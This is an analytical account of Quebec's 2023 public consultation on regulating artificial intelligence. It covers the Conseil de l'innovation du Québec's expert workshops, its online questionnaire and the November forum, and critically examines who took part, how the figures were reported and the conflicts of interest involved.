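# Quebec's 2023 public consultation and forum on regulating artificial intelligence

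## The mandate and the expert workshops, April to October 2023

In April 2023 the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council), an advisory body on innovation, to lead a public consultation on how the province should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Council held workshops with experts through the summer and early autumn, opened an online questionnaire to anyone from 8 June to 14 July, and held a public forum in Montreal on 2 November. It delivered its recommendations in January 2024 in a report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"). The official name for the exercise was a "réflexion collective" (collective reflection). The workshops took up most of it and produced the proposals that the public heard at the forum.

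The Quebec government created the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council) to stimulate innovation in companies and in society. In the release that opened the consultation, the Council described its work as advising the government on innovation strategy and steering firms towards expertise and funding (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023). Its director general, Luc Sirois, was also the province's chief innovator. Since 31 January 2023 it had included Forum IA Québec, an organisation of the local AI sector. The Council was therefore promoting the use of AI as well as advising on its regulation. The Ministry of Economy, Innovation and Energy (the ministry), which gave the Council its mandate, had the same double interest, since the government's innovation strategy included 217.2 million dollars for AI measures.

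### Why spring 2023

In its *Cahier de réflexion* (2023), a booklet for the workshop participants, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec counted more than 580 small and medium-sized AI firms in the province, as well as laboratories belonging to Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. ChatGPT had been in the headlines for months when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on 22 March asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded the research institute Mila, signed it. Nine days later the Montreal daily *Le Devoir* ran an opinion piece by Céline Castets-Renard and Benoît Pelletier of the University of Ottawa, who wanted a democratic debate on the development of AI. Both later took part in the Council's work on governance.

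The federal Parliament was considering Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Quebec had no law specific to AI and no bill on the way. Existing law on fundamental rights, civil liability and privacy still applied to AI, as the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's two co-leads on governance explained in *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*. But these laws fit AI poorly in places. For instance, the rules on automated decisions in Quebec's 2021 privacy reform protected people only where a machine made the whole decision. The co-leads also held that both Parliament and Quebec's National Assembly could legislate on AI, each within its own powers.

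The open letter's influence on the mandate is unclear. In *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie traced the decision to a non-partisan meeting on 12 April between AI experts and elected members of the different parties, and did not mention the letter. The letter had been published three weeks earlier, so a connection is plausible, but only the dates support it.

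### What the government promised

On 27 April the minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, made the mandate official, and his office named four people to lead groups of experts. On 4 May the Council announced six themes and named ten people. On 12 May it held its first meeting with the co-leads, who would run the themes with it.

The minister's office had promised "public forums" and said that recommendations might come in the autumn. In May and in its June booklet, the Council also said there would be more than one forum, and it committed itself to the end of autumn. By October it was aiming for the end of the year, according to its *Rapport d'activités préliminaire* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023). The report arrived in January 2024, after only one forum had been held.

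The missing forums matter much more than the delay of some weeks, because in the plan of 4 May they were the only way for civil society to take part after the consultation of experts. The Council did add the questionnaire, explaining that the workshops could take only a limited number of people. The minister's office had also promised to publish what the groups produced. The Council kept that promise by publishing a file on each theme, but it held back the workshop notes to accompany the final report, so people could not read them before answering the questionnaire or coming to the forum.

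### The six themes and their co-leads

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec and the ministry chose the six themes together, according to the Council's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024). The Council then chose the fifteen co-leads. It was still recruiting them when it announced the themes, so some joined after the themes were set.

| Theme | Co-leads | Workshops | People consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
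| 1. Governance of AI | Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke); Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, the engineers' professional order) | 2 | 25 |
| 2. Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (Fonds de recherche du Québec, the public research fund); Julien Billot (Scale AI, an industry cluster); Luc Vinet (IVADO, a university-based AI consortium) | 4 | 43 |
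| 3. Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (CISSS de la Montérégie-Ouest, a regional health authority); Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation, the education advisory council); Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec, the public electricity company) | 2 | 30 |
| 4. Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO, a research centre); Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) | 2 | 29 |
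| 5. Other effects on society: democracy, environment, arts and culture | Lyse Langlois (OBVIA, an observatory on the effects of AI); Jocelyn Maclure (Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, the ethics commission); Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, an AI expertise centre) | 3 | 35 |
| 6. Quebec's role in international regulation | Valérie Pisano (Mila); Catherine Régis (Université de Montréal and the Global Partnership on AI) | 1 | 11 |

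The last column counts names in the annex to the final activity report, where nine people appear under more than one theme.

Seven of the fifteen co-leads came from universities, research centres and AI institutes, and five from public bodies. Industry, the unions and the professional orders (the bodies that regulate licensed professions) had one each. None came from a consumer or community organisation. Gingras, the union leader, was not on the 4 May list of ten names.

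Choosing leaders from inside the field can create conflicts of interest. This is easiest to see in theme 2, which covered how the state should spend public money on AI. The three co-leads ran a research fund, an industry cluster and a university consortium, all of which handle such money. In the notes printed in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, participants recommend renting high-performance computing to small firms and suggest that IVADO could provide it. IVADO's director co-led the group that made this suggestion, though the idea may well be sensible.

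### How the work ran

The Council began by holding one scoping meeting per theme between 23 May and 5 June, and held nine follow-up meetings with co-leads between 30 May and 28 August. The meetings were meant to settle what the mandate meant, which issues belonged to each theme and whom to consult. The June booklet set out the results as six scoping notes. The questions for theme 1 included which uses of AI Quebec should ban, allow under conditions or encourage. The Council told the groups that they could change the questions as they went. The booklet is dated 4 June, one day before the scoping meeting on theme 5, so the Council had probably drafted at least that note before the co-leads met to discuss it.

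The Council and its helpers then prepared background reports by reviewing literature, interviewing experts and gathering documents from bodies such as the Quebec bar. The Council also met officials from more than twelve ministries in one workshop, and seven of those ministries supplied lists of their own AI reports and projects. The booklet had promised a survey of the state of affairs on every theme, but the Council published no report on work or international regulation. Of the five background reports it published, one was on governance, two were on investment, one was on public administration, and one was on democracy, environment and culture.

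The fourteen workshops ran from 9 June to 2 October. According to the booklet, experts would meet twice. At the first session, they would name the main issues and offer preliminary recommendations. At the second, they would use the background research to check facts, air disagreements and consider how each recommendation would affect people. Themes 1, 3 and 4 followed that plan, as did each half of theme 2. Theme 5 had one workshop for each of its three subjects, all in the same week of August, and theme 6 had one in June. Experts on those subjects had no second workshop to review the conclusions, though both themes also had discussion groups. The Council and the co-leads held working sessions on the recommendations on 29 and 30 September, before the last two workshops.

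At the workshops, the co-leads asked participants a few set questions. On 19 June, at a Montreal university hospital, they asked the theme 3 group what risks and opportunities AI brought to public services, what "responsible" meant for a state, and what the state should do. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'état* records the questions and summarizes the answers. In the theme 2 workshop on the private sector, the discussion strayed from investment goals to obstacles, and participants disagreed over whether the state should back a few strategic industries or AI across the whole economy.

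Between workshops, the co-leads and the Council held small discussion groups and individual interviews. The booklet described the planned sessions as semi-structured conversations of 30 to 90 minutes, with Council staff present. Specialists could also have their own texts included in the record. The theme 2 file contains an extra recommendation on intellectual property that seven people helped to prepare, most of them from law firms or from Axelys, an organisation that brings public research to market.

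Aviseo, a strategy consulting firm, helped the Council write up the discussions. The notes are detailed and record disagreement, but they attribute views to "participants", "some respondents" or "one participant", without names or tallies, so a reader cannot tell a company's position from a union's. The co-leads also wrote their own reports for themes 1 and 5. The files on themes 2, 3 and 4 have no such report, and for theme 4 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) relied on the Aviseo notes.

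### Theme 1 as an example

The governance group is the fullest example of the method. Its file lists 24 people consulted, and the annex lists one more, from the privacy commission. Fourteen of the 24 worked at universities or colleges, many of them in law. The others included two AI company executives, the head of the privacy commission, a director at the financial regulator, a vice-president of the national standards council and representatives of the professional orders. None represented a union, consumer association or community group, although this group would discuss what an AI law should contain.

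The members met on 9 June at a Université de Montréal campus and agreed on six main challenges, including weak public understanding of AI, the difficulty of assigning responsibility for harm, and the need for rules that can keep up with the technology. Some suggested letting companies partly regulate themselves, but others were very sceptical. Over July and August the co-leads held four meetings in smaller groups and took written contributions from experts who could not attend. The group discussed a draft on 2 October, and the co-leads finished their report by the end of the month. In it they called for a framework law, a general statute that leaves the detail to regulations.

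One summer of meetings was little time to prepare a report that asks a legislature for a new statute, and Hulin and Larivière-Mantha acknowledged the limits. They did not claim to be exhaustive or to work out the content of a future law, citing the "tight summer schedule" among other reasons. They could treat some points only in general terms and others not at all. They did not discuss copyright, a federal matter, in detail.

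They worked from the Council's template but refused to use the phrase "responsible AI", which appears in the Council's booklet, because in their view only the people who design, develop and use a technology can be responsible.

### Who was in the room

The Council invited people for their technical or social expertise and chose them jointly with the co-leads. In May it had also given an email address for anyone interested in contributing, but neither activity report records how many people wrote or what came of their messages.

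Close to 70 of the 163 people in the main list of the final annex are listed with a university or college. About 25 came from companies, consultancies and law firms, including IBM, Ubisoft, Bombardier and several Quebec AI start-ups. Roughly as many came from AI institutes, applied research centres and organisations that support innovation. Two general employers' groups took part, the Conseil du patronat and the federation of chambers of commerce. So did three unions besides Gingras's: the CSN and the FTQ, both large federations, and the SFPQ, which represents public servants. Each union sent one person, who worked on theme 4, and the SFPQ's representative also worked on theme 3. A coalition for the diversity of cultural expressions and Culture pour tous represented the cultural sector. A coalition of community organisations for workforce development and an adult education institute joined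 the discussion of work. Two patient partners, people who bring a patient's experience to the health system, joined theme 3.

A separate list includes 46 officials, seven of them federal. Six of the seven worked for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible for C-27. The Council met with the department three times that summer.

The full list has gaps that are harder to see in the Council's descriptions of its diversity. It includes no consumer association, civil liberties group, First Nations or Inuit organisation, or group representing immigrants, disabled people or students. Quebec's human rights commission is also missing. Bengio is not on the list either, although Mila had two people in theme 6 and the governance co-leads listed one of his essays among their sources.

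The Council needed usable advice in a few months, and inviting participants let it consult people who knew privacy law, hospital data or collective agreements in detail, some of whom would have to apply any new rules. A citizens' assembly, whose members are drawn by lot to resemble the population, would have needed time just to learn the subject. But the Council could not justifiably treat agreement among the people it invited as agreement in Quebec. The make-up of a group could also shape its conclusions. The theme 2 research group, made up largely of researchers, research managers and funders, found media coverage of AI too negative and wanted training for journalists. The theme 5 group on democracy, which included a manager from the public broadcaster Radio-Canada and a professor from a media school, called for stronger journalism and more public trust in it, according to its notes in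 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les autres impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle*.

### How many experts, how many meetings

The Council's headline figure is "nearly 250" experts. The annexes to its final activity report list 163 people consulted, 46 officials and 15 co-leads, for a total of 224. The thematic files include at least seven more people, such as David Rolnick of McGill University, which brings the total to at least 231. "Nearly 250" is therefore generous, and it covers civil servants as well as outside experts. The Council does not explain the figure. Adding its project team, the Aviseo consultants and the research and support staff to the 224 gives 249, but those people were running the consultation. In October, the Council had claimed "more than 200" and listed 219 names, five fewer than in the final report.

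In October the Council reported more than 35 meetings and workshops, but in January it reported more than 25 for the same months. The January annex nevertheless gives dates for 46 meetings, one more than the October annex. Both figures are correct as minimums, and the Council most likely changed which meetings it counted. Without the twenty meetings that only the Council and the co-leads attended, 26 remain: fourteen workshops, six discussion groups and six meetings with government or standards bodies, some of which other organisations had convened.

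For the first two theme 2 workshops, the activity report gives 9 June for research and 27 June for the private sector, while the thematic file reverses the dates. For theme 1, the activity report lists three discussion groups, but the co-leads counted four. Neither activity report gives the number or dates of the individual interviews, so the total number of conversations exceeded 46 by an unknown amount.

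## The online questionnaire, June to October 2023

Anyone could answer the Council's online questionnaire, whereas the Council chose who attended its workshops. It received 601 questionnaires between 8 June and 14 July 2023 and accepted 422 as valid. The results appeared in October in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023). Most respondents had a university degree and considered themselves specialists in some field, so the percentages describe a well-informed group with an interest in AI and are a poor guide to what Quebecers in general thought.

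### The questions

In its June booklet, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec asked to hear from people with practical experience, an informed opinion or specialist knowledge. In its release of 8 June, it made a broader invitation to anyone with expertise or a point of view on the effects of AI, including its effects on leisure and family life (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023). People could answer for themselves or for an organisation.

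In the closed questions, the Council asked how AI would affect respondents within five years, what its main benefits and risks were, how Quebec should regulate it and which principles AI systems should respect. It also asked how comfortable people were with heavy use of AI in various fields, and how urgent certain government actions were. People could pick up to three benefits, risks and principles, but only one approach to regulation. They could explain many of these choices in their own words.

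Respondents could also write about one of the six themes. For every theme, the Council asked which "priority actions" the government should take, so anyone who wanted no action had to reject the question. The Council counted 365 responses to this part, of which 20% dealt with work and employment, 15% with governance, 7% with the state's own use of AI and 6% with international regulation.

The form suited organisations badly. The Council told people responding for an organisation to answer all the later questions on its behalf, but these included questions about gender, age and the language spoken at home. Each organisation also counted as one respondent, whether it was a small consultancy or the CSN union federation.

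Most respondents agreed to let the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec publish their answers. The Council put those answers in a compendium on its website, according to its final activity report. Readers can therefore compare the Council's summary with some of the original answers, which they cannot do for the workshops.

### From 586,000 impressions to 422 valid answers

The Council advertised the questionnaire with a press release, its newsletter, social media posts and digital advertisements in *La Presse* and *Le Devoir*. Luc Sirois, Quebec's chief innovator, wrote an open letter in *La Presse*. The experts, the co-leads and the ministry shared the call through their networks. IVADO (2023), whose director co-led theme 2, did not post a notice about the call until 24 July, ten days after the deadline.

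The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec reported in October that the campaign had produced about 586,000 impressions and 6,300 visits to the web page. An impression is one display of the call on a screen, so a single reader could account for many. There was roughly one visit for every 93 impressions and one submitted questionnaire for every ten visits.

Many of the 601 submissions were incomplete or carried a false name. The Council kept a questionnaire if the respondent had met three conditions:

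- given a first and last name;
- answered the demographic questions;
- answered at least one of the questions on AI.

Under a fourth rule, the Council kept only the most recent of any duplicate questionnaires. It discarded 179 questionnaires in all and did not say how many failed each rule. It reported that 70.8% of the questionnaires were valid, but 422 out of 601 is 70.2%. A total of 596 would give 70.8%, so the Council may have used an earlier count.

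These rules removed little beyond obvious junk, because a response needed only one answer about AI to pass. The Council acknowledged that it had not verified anyone's identity, so a person could have used a plausible fake name. There is no sign that this happened widely.

### Who answered

About 77% of respondents answered for themselves and 23% for an organisation. Eighty-nine per cent had a university degree, compared with 34% of the general population, and 82% worked full time, compared with 53%. Twenty-nine per cent called themselves specialists in AI and 53% specialists in another field. Every administrative region except the Côte-Nord had at least one respondent. Montreal was overrepresented by 22% relative to its population, which the Council attributed to the concentration of the AI industry there.

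The Council noted that AI professionals, people in arts and culture, and representatives of the professional orders sent many contributions. It noticed a large influx when SODEC, the provincial agency that funds cultural businesses, relayed the call, but it did not say how many people came this way. Their influence is clear in the written answers, where copyright comes up under all four approaches to regulation that the Council offered.

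About 80 organisations appear in the Council's list of those that answered in their own name. Some are missing, because the Council listed an organisation only if the respondent had given a matching professional email address. The list includes:

- the CSN and its teachers' federation;
- nine professional orders, among them those of nurses, pharmacists, dentists and translators;
- IBM Canada and Quebec technology firms such as Vooban and Zetane Systems;
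- the music industry association ADISQ, the comedy company Juste pour rire and RAAV, which represents visual artists;
- Revenu Québec, the provincial tax agency, and the Ministère du Conseil exécutif, the premier's own department.

The AI safety group Gouvernance et sécurité de l'IA Canada (GSIA.ca) also answered the questionnaire. It later submitted briefs on Bill C-27 to the federal Parliament, the second of which was *Commentaires sur les modifications du ministre et recommandations mises à jour* (2024).

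The questionnaire widened the consultation, especially to the health professions and cultural businesses. But the CSN, IBM, Vooban and the coalition for the diversity of cultural expressions, which all answered it, also sent people to the workshops. Most of the groups missing from the workshops were missing from the questionnaire too. The Council's list includes no consumer association, civil liberties group, or First Nations or Inuit organisation, though members of such groups may have answered as individuals.

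### Expected effects and risks

Sixty-eight per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives within five years, and 21% expected a negative one. The Council said one might have expected a different result, given the public discussion of AI's problems. The result is less surprising given that nearly three in ten respondents were AI specialists. The Council also cautioned that people who expected to benefit could still see risks.

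Each person could choose up to three risks, and the percentages are shares of all selections, not of respondents. Manipulation of public opinion received 20% of selections, the security of individuals, institutions and nations 19%, jobs 7% and the environment 4%. If all 422 respondents chose three risks, about 60% of them chose manipulation of public opinion and 21% chose jobs. If they chose two on average, the figures would be 40% and 14%. The order of the risks is the same in each case, but the share of respondents who chose jobs would be 7% only if everyone chose a single risk.

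Even the corrected figure would understate the concern about work, because respondents could name only three concerns. A fifth of the optional contributions on themes were about work, and many of those respondents feared that AI would destroy whole sectors of employment. Visual artists and others in culture were prominent among them. Several wanted full control over their works, or at least fair payment when developers used the works to train AI without consent. Some respondents also thought that employees should be able to refuse to train a system that might replace them.

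Respondents added other risks in their own words, including an arms race, loss of control over Quebec's data and a decline in the ability to think critically, especially among children. The Council's list included the possibility that attention would go to the wrong risks, at the expense of larger and less predictable ones.

The Council asked people how comfortable they were with organisations relying "massively" on AI to serve the public, and the answers varied widely by field. Between 78% and 82% were comfortable with this in transport, energy and natural resources, compared with 36% to 56% in education, media, arts and culture, immigration and justice. The Council explained that the first group of fields is about productivity, while the second calls for subjectivity or judgement. That is plausible, although artists' fears for their own livelihoods could also have lowered the figure for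 the arts.

The question on urgency gave the government little help in deciding what to do first, because between 80% and 85% of respondents rated each proposed action but one as urgent or very urgent. The exception, promoting studies in science and technology, reached 55%. The Council concluded that people expected a great deal from the government.

### How respondents wanted Quebec to regulate AI

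Legal liability was the most popular approach, chosen by 34.8% of respondents. Controls and audits received 14.5%, and standards and certification 14.2%. The remaining 36.5% covers regulation by level of risk and any other answers. Many people objected to having to choose, because the approaches can work together. For instance, an audit can produce the evidence needed to hold a company liable.

The 34.8% also combines two different positions. The question did not specify who would be liable, and the written answers fell into two broad types. Some respondents wanted to hold individual users responsible. They distrusted state intervention and feared that detailed rules would slow innovation, burden small firms and drive jobs to places with fewer rules. Others wanted to hold developers responsible, including for damage caused by a system's harmful advice. They feared that AI companies would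 escape the law, as they thought large technology companies already did. Several respondents wanted both. Since the Council did not count the answers of each type, a government could not tell from the figure whether respondents wanted lighter or stricter regulation.

The Council also had not specified whether certification, another option, would be compulsory before a product could go on sale or would simply help buyers tell good systems from bad. The vast majority of those who explained this choice assumed that it would be compulsory. One respondent who worked in AI supported compulsory certification, saying from experience that commercial pressure led to excessive risks and that employees who wanted to act responsibly were sometimes ignored.

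On a second question, about how to reduce risk, 52.4% of respondents wanted the government to identify potentially risky uses of AI and regulate them according to the severity of the risk, without banning them outright. The other options were to ban risky uses before release, regulate only uses whose risks had been demonstrated, or protect people's rights without trying to identify risky uses.

Risk-based regulation got more support in the second question than in the first. In the second, 221 people (52.4%) chose it. In the first, at most 146 can have chosen it, because liability came first with 147. At least 75 people therefore chose it in the second question after choosing something else in the first. Their answers may be consistent, since a person can want liability as the main tool and also want stricter rules for riskier systems.

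Even among people who chose the majority option, a few wrote that regulation could go as far as outright bans on certain systems. Others in this group wanted compulsory risk assessments that could delay a product, or emphasized transparent algorithms and reliable data. The Council found it hard to identify a consensus among them beyond statements of principle. Some also doubted that the government could adapt fast enough or pay for proper enforcement.

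Respondents at one end of the range feared losing control of AI altogether. Some supporters of bans before release thought AI could wipe out humanity and compared it to the nuclear threat. Some of those who chose security as a leading principle feared that a system could develop destructive capabilities and escape human control. Others asked for more work on safety mechanisms instead of ever more powerful systems, and one wanted essential services to keep a non-digital backup. In the contributions on governance, a minority called for a general moratorium, after which the state would gradually authorise development.

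At the other end, a minority thought that the state should not regulate AI because regulation would do harm. Respondents who wanted only to protect individual rights were close to this view but accepted general legal standards. They doubted that officials could predict where the technology was going or set a level of acceptable risk without political interference. The Council did not report how many respondents were in the minorities that feared extinction, wanted a moratorium or opposed all regulation.

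Many practical proposals fell between these positions, often each made by a single respondent. They included an impact assessment whenever the government buys a system to support decisions, a professional order for AI workers, and a Quebec language model overseen by an independent body, with watermarks to make its output traceable. Another respondent wanted companies to keep logs of their systems' answers so that somebody could later establish who was responsible. These proposals are closer than the percentages to what the Council had said it was looking for.

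### Summarising nearly 100,000 words

Respondents wrote almost 100,000 words, an average of about 235 per valid questionnaire. The Council summarised the answers using what it called "semantic analysis". For each question, the analysts extracted the key ideas, grouped them into categories, and rewrote the categories as paragraphs of argument.

The Council did not say who coded the answers, whether they used software, or whether a second person checked the categories. It published no list of categories with the number of answers in each. The consulting firm Aviseo may have done some of this work, since the October activity report lists its staff under research, writing and synthesis for all the themes. The Council credited the firm in its workshop notes, such as *Le rôle du Québec dans l'encadrement international de l'IA* (2024), but credited nobody with the analysis of the questionnaire.

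The missing counts make the summary hard to weigh. "One respondent" is clear, but "some", "several" and "many" could each cover a wide range of numbers. For instance, the Council reported a consensus that auditors should be independent and competent. That passage covers the people who chose audits as their preferred approach, who were 14.5% of 422, or 61 people, and not all of them necessarily wrote a comment. The claim may well be true of those who did, but without a count readers can't tell how many people agreed.

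### Informed ideas and public opinion

The Council stated that the sample was not representative of Quebec's population and that the results did not reflect public opinion, since most respondents called themselves experts. It said its aim was to gather new ideas, sources of inspiration and well-supported arguments from informed people. It had no doubt that it had succeeded, having received more than 400 contributions and nearly 100,000 words.

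An unrepresentative sample is not a serious flaw when the aim is to collect ideas, since a pharmacist's good proposal is useful whether or not most pharmacists agree. But the number of words respondents wrote is weak evidence of success, because it doesn't measure how new their ideas were or how well they argued for them. The Council also devoted much of its analysis to percentages, which matter less for this aim than for measuring opinion. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Cahier de participation* (2023), the booklet for the November forum, presented the questionnaire as a way to ensure diverse views from AI experts and from "l'ensemble de la société" (society as a whole). The respondents' level of education alone makes "society as a whole" an overstatement.

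Few outside accounts of the questionnaire exist. Diane Poitras, the privacy commission's head and a member of the governance group, mentioned it briefly to a federal parliamentary committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca. The Council opened the call for contributions on 8 June, the day before the first workshop, though Poitras described it as coming after the workshops.

When the questionnaire closed, every theme except theme 6 still had workshops to come. The Council promised to give its analysis of the answers to the co-leads, the experts and the ministry, and expected it to inform later workshops. But the analysis is dated October, and the workshops ended on 2 October. Unless the Council shared earlier drafts, most of the experts finished their workshops without seeing the results. The co-leads had more time, with working sessions on the recommendations on 18 October and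 27 November.

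## The public forum of 2 November 2023

The Council held its forum on a Thursday at the Centre Mont-Royal, a conference centre in Montreal, and streamed it online. Anyone could register. The expert workshops had ended a month earlier, and speakers presented the groups' findings and preliminary recommendations by theme. The audience had a fair amount of time to respond and could do so in several ways, but the Council and the co-leads had little time left to act on the responses.

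### Who attended

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec counted nearly 1,500 registrations for the forum in its final activity report, and about 250 of these people attended in person. The report's summary describes the registrations as "more than 1,500" people who had come together and discussed the proposals, and the Conseil's *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024) refers to nearly 1,500 people brought together. Many people who register for an online event never watch it, and the activity report does not show how many of the other 1,250 or so connected, or for how long, so only the 250 in the hall are known to have attended.

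Many of the attendees may have already taken part in the consultation. The Council reported that the forum brought together hundreds of the consultation's experts for the first time. Some of them may have watched online, but if as few as 125 came in person, they made up half the in-person audience. The Council's figures do not show how many attendees had not taken part in the earlier work.

### The opening

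The master of ceremonies, Christian Bouchard, began by reading a fable that ChatGPT had written in the style of La Fontaine, the seventeenth-century French poet. A fox wants technology to flourish without laws, and an owl asks what will happen once AI surpasses humans. The moral is to be cautious. The Council printed the prompt in its activity report. Its writer had partly decided the outcome by asking for an owl with a "more prudent" approach and a fox in favour of "laisser-aller", a French expression that suggests carelessness as much as freedom.

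The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec printed the rest of the programme in the participation booklet, which does not record late changes or overruns. Five talks had to fit into the first hour:

- Pierre Fitzgibbon, the economy minister, welcomed participants remotely.
- Frantz Saintellemy of the technology company LeddarTech spoke on AI as "a world of possibility". He was also a board member on the Council's project team.
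- Yoshua Bengio spoke remotely on governing the risks of AI and making it safe.
- Ollivier Dyens, a literature professor at McGill University, spoke on becoming more human with technology.
- Luc Sirois, the chief innovator, presented "a Quebec model unique in the world".

The programme lists nineteen speakers, sixteen of whom had worked on the consultation as co-leads, experts, support staff or members of the Council's team. The other three were Bengio and two ministers. Since Bengio spoke before anyone had presented a recommendation, outside criticism of the proposals had to come from the audience.

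### The sessions and their proposals

| Session | Speakers | Minutes of talks | Minutes for the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, Éric Gingras | 20 | 25 |
| Effects on society | Lyse Langlois, François Boucher, Marie-Julie Desrochers, Sasha Luccioni | 50 | 35 |
| Governance of AI | Anne-Sophie Hulin, Sophie Larivière-Mantha | 20 | 25 |
| Use of AI by the state | Monique Brodeur, Kathy Malas | 25 | 20 |
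| Research and investment | Luc Vinet, Carole Jabet, Julien Billot | 40 | 35 |

The session on work covered how to protect workers and prepare them for AI. According to the booklet, the group's proposals were meant to soften or prevent the shocks AI could cause in some industries by eliminating jobs or changing them deeply. The group was also to pay particular attention to vulnerable communities. Gingras was the only union leader among the day's speakers.

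In the session on society, Langlois gave a ten-minute introduction, then a panel discussed democracy, culture and the environment. The co-leads' report, in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file on the theme, makes recommendations on all three. These include having the government require digital platforms to open their data to designated researchers, who could then study disinformation, energy use or how easily people find Quebec's cultural works. The co-leads also wanted more money for measuring the environmental footprint of AI systems over their whole life cycle, and for research on "frugal" AI, which uses fewer resources.

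Desrochers, who ran the coalition for the diversity of cultural expressions, had taken part in the workshop on culture. Experts there had complained that governments did not treat the arts as a priority and indulged the large web companies. They had asked for artists' representatives to have a place in every deliberative forum on AI, and her place on the panel partly met that request. Some feared that people would lose creative skills, but another compared AI to photography, which had at first seemed to threaten painters and then became an art of its own.

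Hulin and Larivière-Mantha made the most far-reaching proposals. In their report, which the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec later published in the governance file, they recommended a framework law with rules graded by risk. It would ban systems with unacceptable risks, set specific conditions for those with significant risks and apply only general conditions to the rest. The law would cover individuals as well as companies and public bodies, include particular conditions for generative AI, and give victims a way to seek redress. A new body, independent of the government of the day, would carry out inspections, handle complaints and impose penalties. The co-leads also wanted periodic reviews by parliament and a temporary steering committee to respond to urgent cases until the law and the new body were in place.

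The programme set aside twenty minutes for the presenters to explain the proposals and twenty-five minutes for the audience to respond. If each question and answer took three minutes, about eight audience members could speak on the proposed statute and regulator.

Éric Caire, the minister for cybersecurity and digital technology, spoke remotely just after lunch on "the Quebec state, pioneer of responsible AI". The experts who discussed the state's own use of AI had been more critical. According to the workshop notes published by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, they found that public bodies lacked a good understanding of AI, and several considered the absence of standards for its use in government a risk. They wanted the state to tell citizens when they were dealing with an AI system, and to let anyone dissatisfied with its answer reach a person.

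They also wanted ministries to share much more data with each other. Some preferred a single structure, while others preferred a system that left the data where it was and controlled access to it. They disagreed on whether companies should have to share data with the state. Brodeur and Malas, who presented this theme, came from education and health, the two services their group had to examine most closely.

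In the last session, Vinet and Jabet spoke about research, and Billot about developing "safer and more ethical" systems. According to notes published by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, experts at their first workshop had set three aims for public investment in companies: productivity, international competitiveness and projects with a positive impact. Safety was not among them. Some experts made proposals closer to the title of Billot's talk, suggesting that companies should have to measure the effects of their AI and could claim the cost from state support programmes. Participants also wanted a neutral outside body to make sure that these assessments were sound.

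Participants favoured flexible research grants that would last three to seven years and tolerate failure, because interdisciplinary projects are risky and current programmes discourage them. One participant proposed explanatory labels on AI systems, like the nutrition tables on food. The experts on private investment also wanted a body to coordinate the AI sector. They named the Council as an organisation that could take on the job, so the Council stood to gain from one of the ideas it was compiling.

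Theme 6, on Quebec's role in international regulation, had no session, and the booklet gives no reason. India Education Diary's *Researchers Uncover Promising Advancements in Enhancing AI Safety* (2023) lists Catherine Régis, one of the theme's co-leads, and Bengio among the participants expected at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, whose second day was 2 November. The summit probably explains why Bengio spoke remotely, but it may not fully explain the missing session. Valérie Pisano, the other co-lead, could have presented the theme, or someone could have stood in, as Jabet and Boucher appear to have done for co-leads from their own organisations. The audience could still raise the subject in the chat or on the wall, but had no proposals on it to discuss.

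### How the audience could respond

People in the hall could ask questions aloud after each session, and those online could type theirs on the streaming platform. Both groups could comment in an open chat throughout the day. Excluding breaks, lunch and the minister's closing remarks, the programme lasted 370 minutes, with 140 set aside for exchanges with the audience. That was almost half the time in the five thematic sessions, which is generous for a conference. But if each question and answer took three minutes, there was time for fewer than fifty questions from everyone who had registered.

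The digital wall could take many more contributions. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec used it to ask two open questions: what people hoped or feared from the regulation of AI in Quebec, and what pleased or worried them in the proposals they were hearing that day. It asked for reasons with both answers. It also invited people to describe their vision of a Quebec shaped by AI in one word, for a word cloud. The Council planned to show the answers live, so early posts could influence later ones. People could send further comments by email.

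Only the second question was about the proposals, and it covered all of them at once. A participant who liked the framework law but distrusted the new regulator could explain that in a post, but someone would have had to sort the posts by subject before the co-leads could make much use of them. The first question largely repeated what the Council had asked in the summer questionnaire, and the word cloud could show participants' mood but not the reasons for it.

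The Council put the wall posts in the same online compendium as the questionnaire responses. In its final activity report, it called the day's exchanges rich but did not count or summarize the posts, chat messages or questions. It had analyzed the 422 questionnaire responses separately.

### "Not a public consultation"

The Council described the purpose of the forum differently over time. In May, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) planned its forums as the phase for civil society. In its October activity report, it said it was organising the forum to "validate" and enrich the directions that had emerged from the work so far. Participants then read in their booklet that the forum "n'est pas une consultation publique" (is not a public consultation) but a place to meet and exchange ideas, and that their answers on the wall would enrich the final report. In January, the Council listed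 the forum with the workshops and the questionnaire, under the heading of listening to stakeholders.

Diane Poitras, the privacy commission's head, said in her federal testimony on openparliament.ca that the forum's objective was to test each group's preliminary findings and recommendations and to get feedback to improve them. The Council had written something similar in October.

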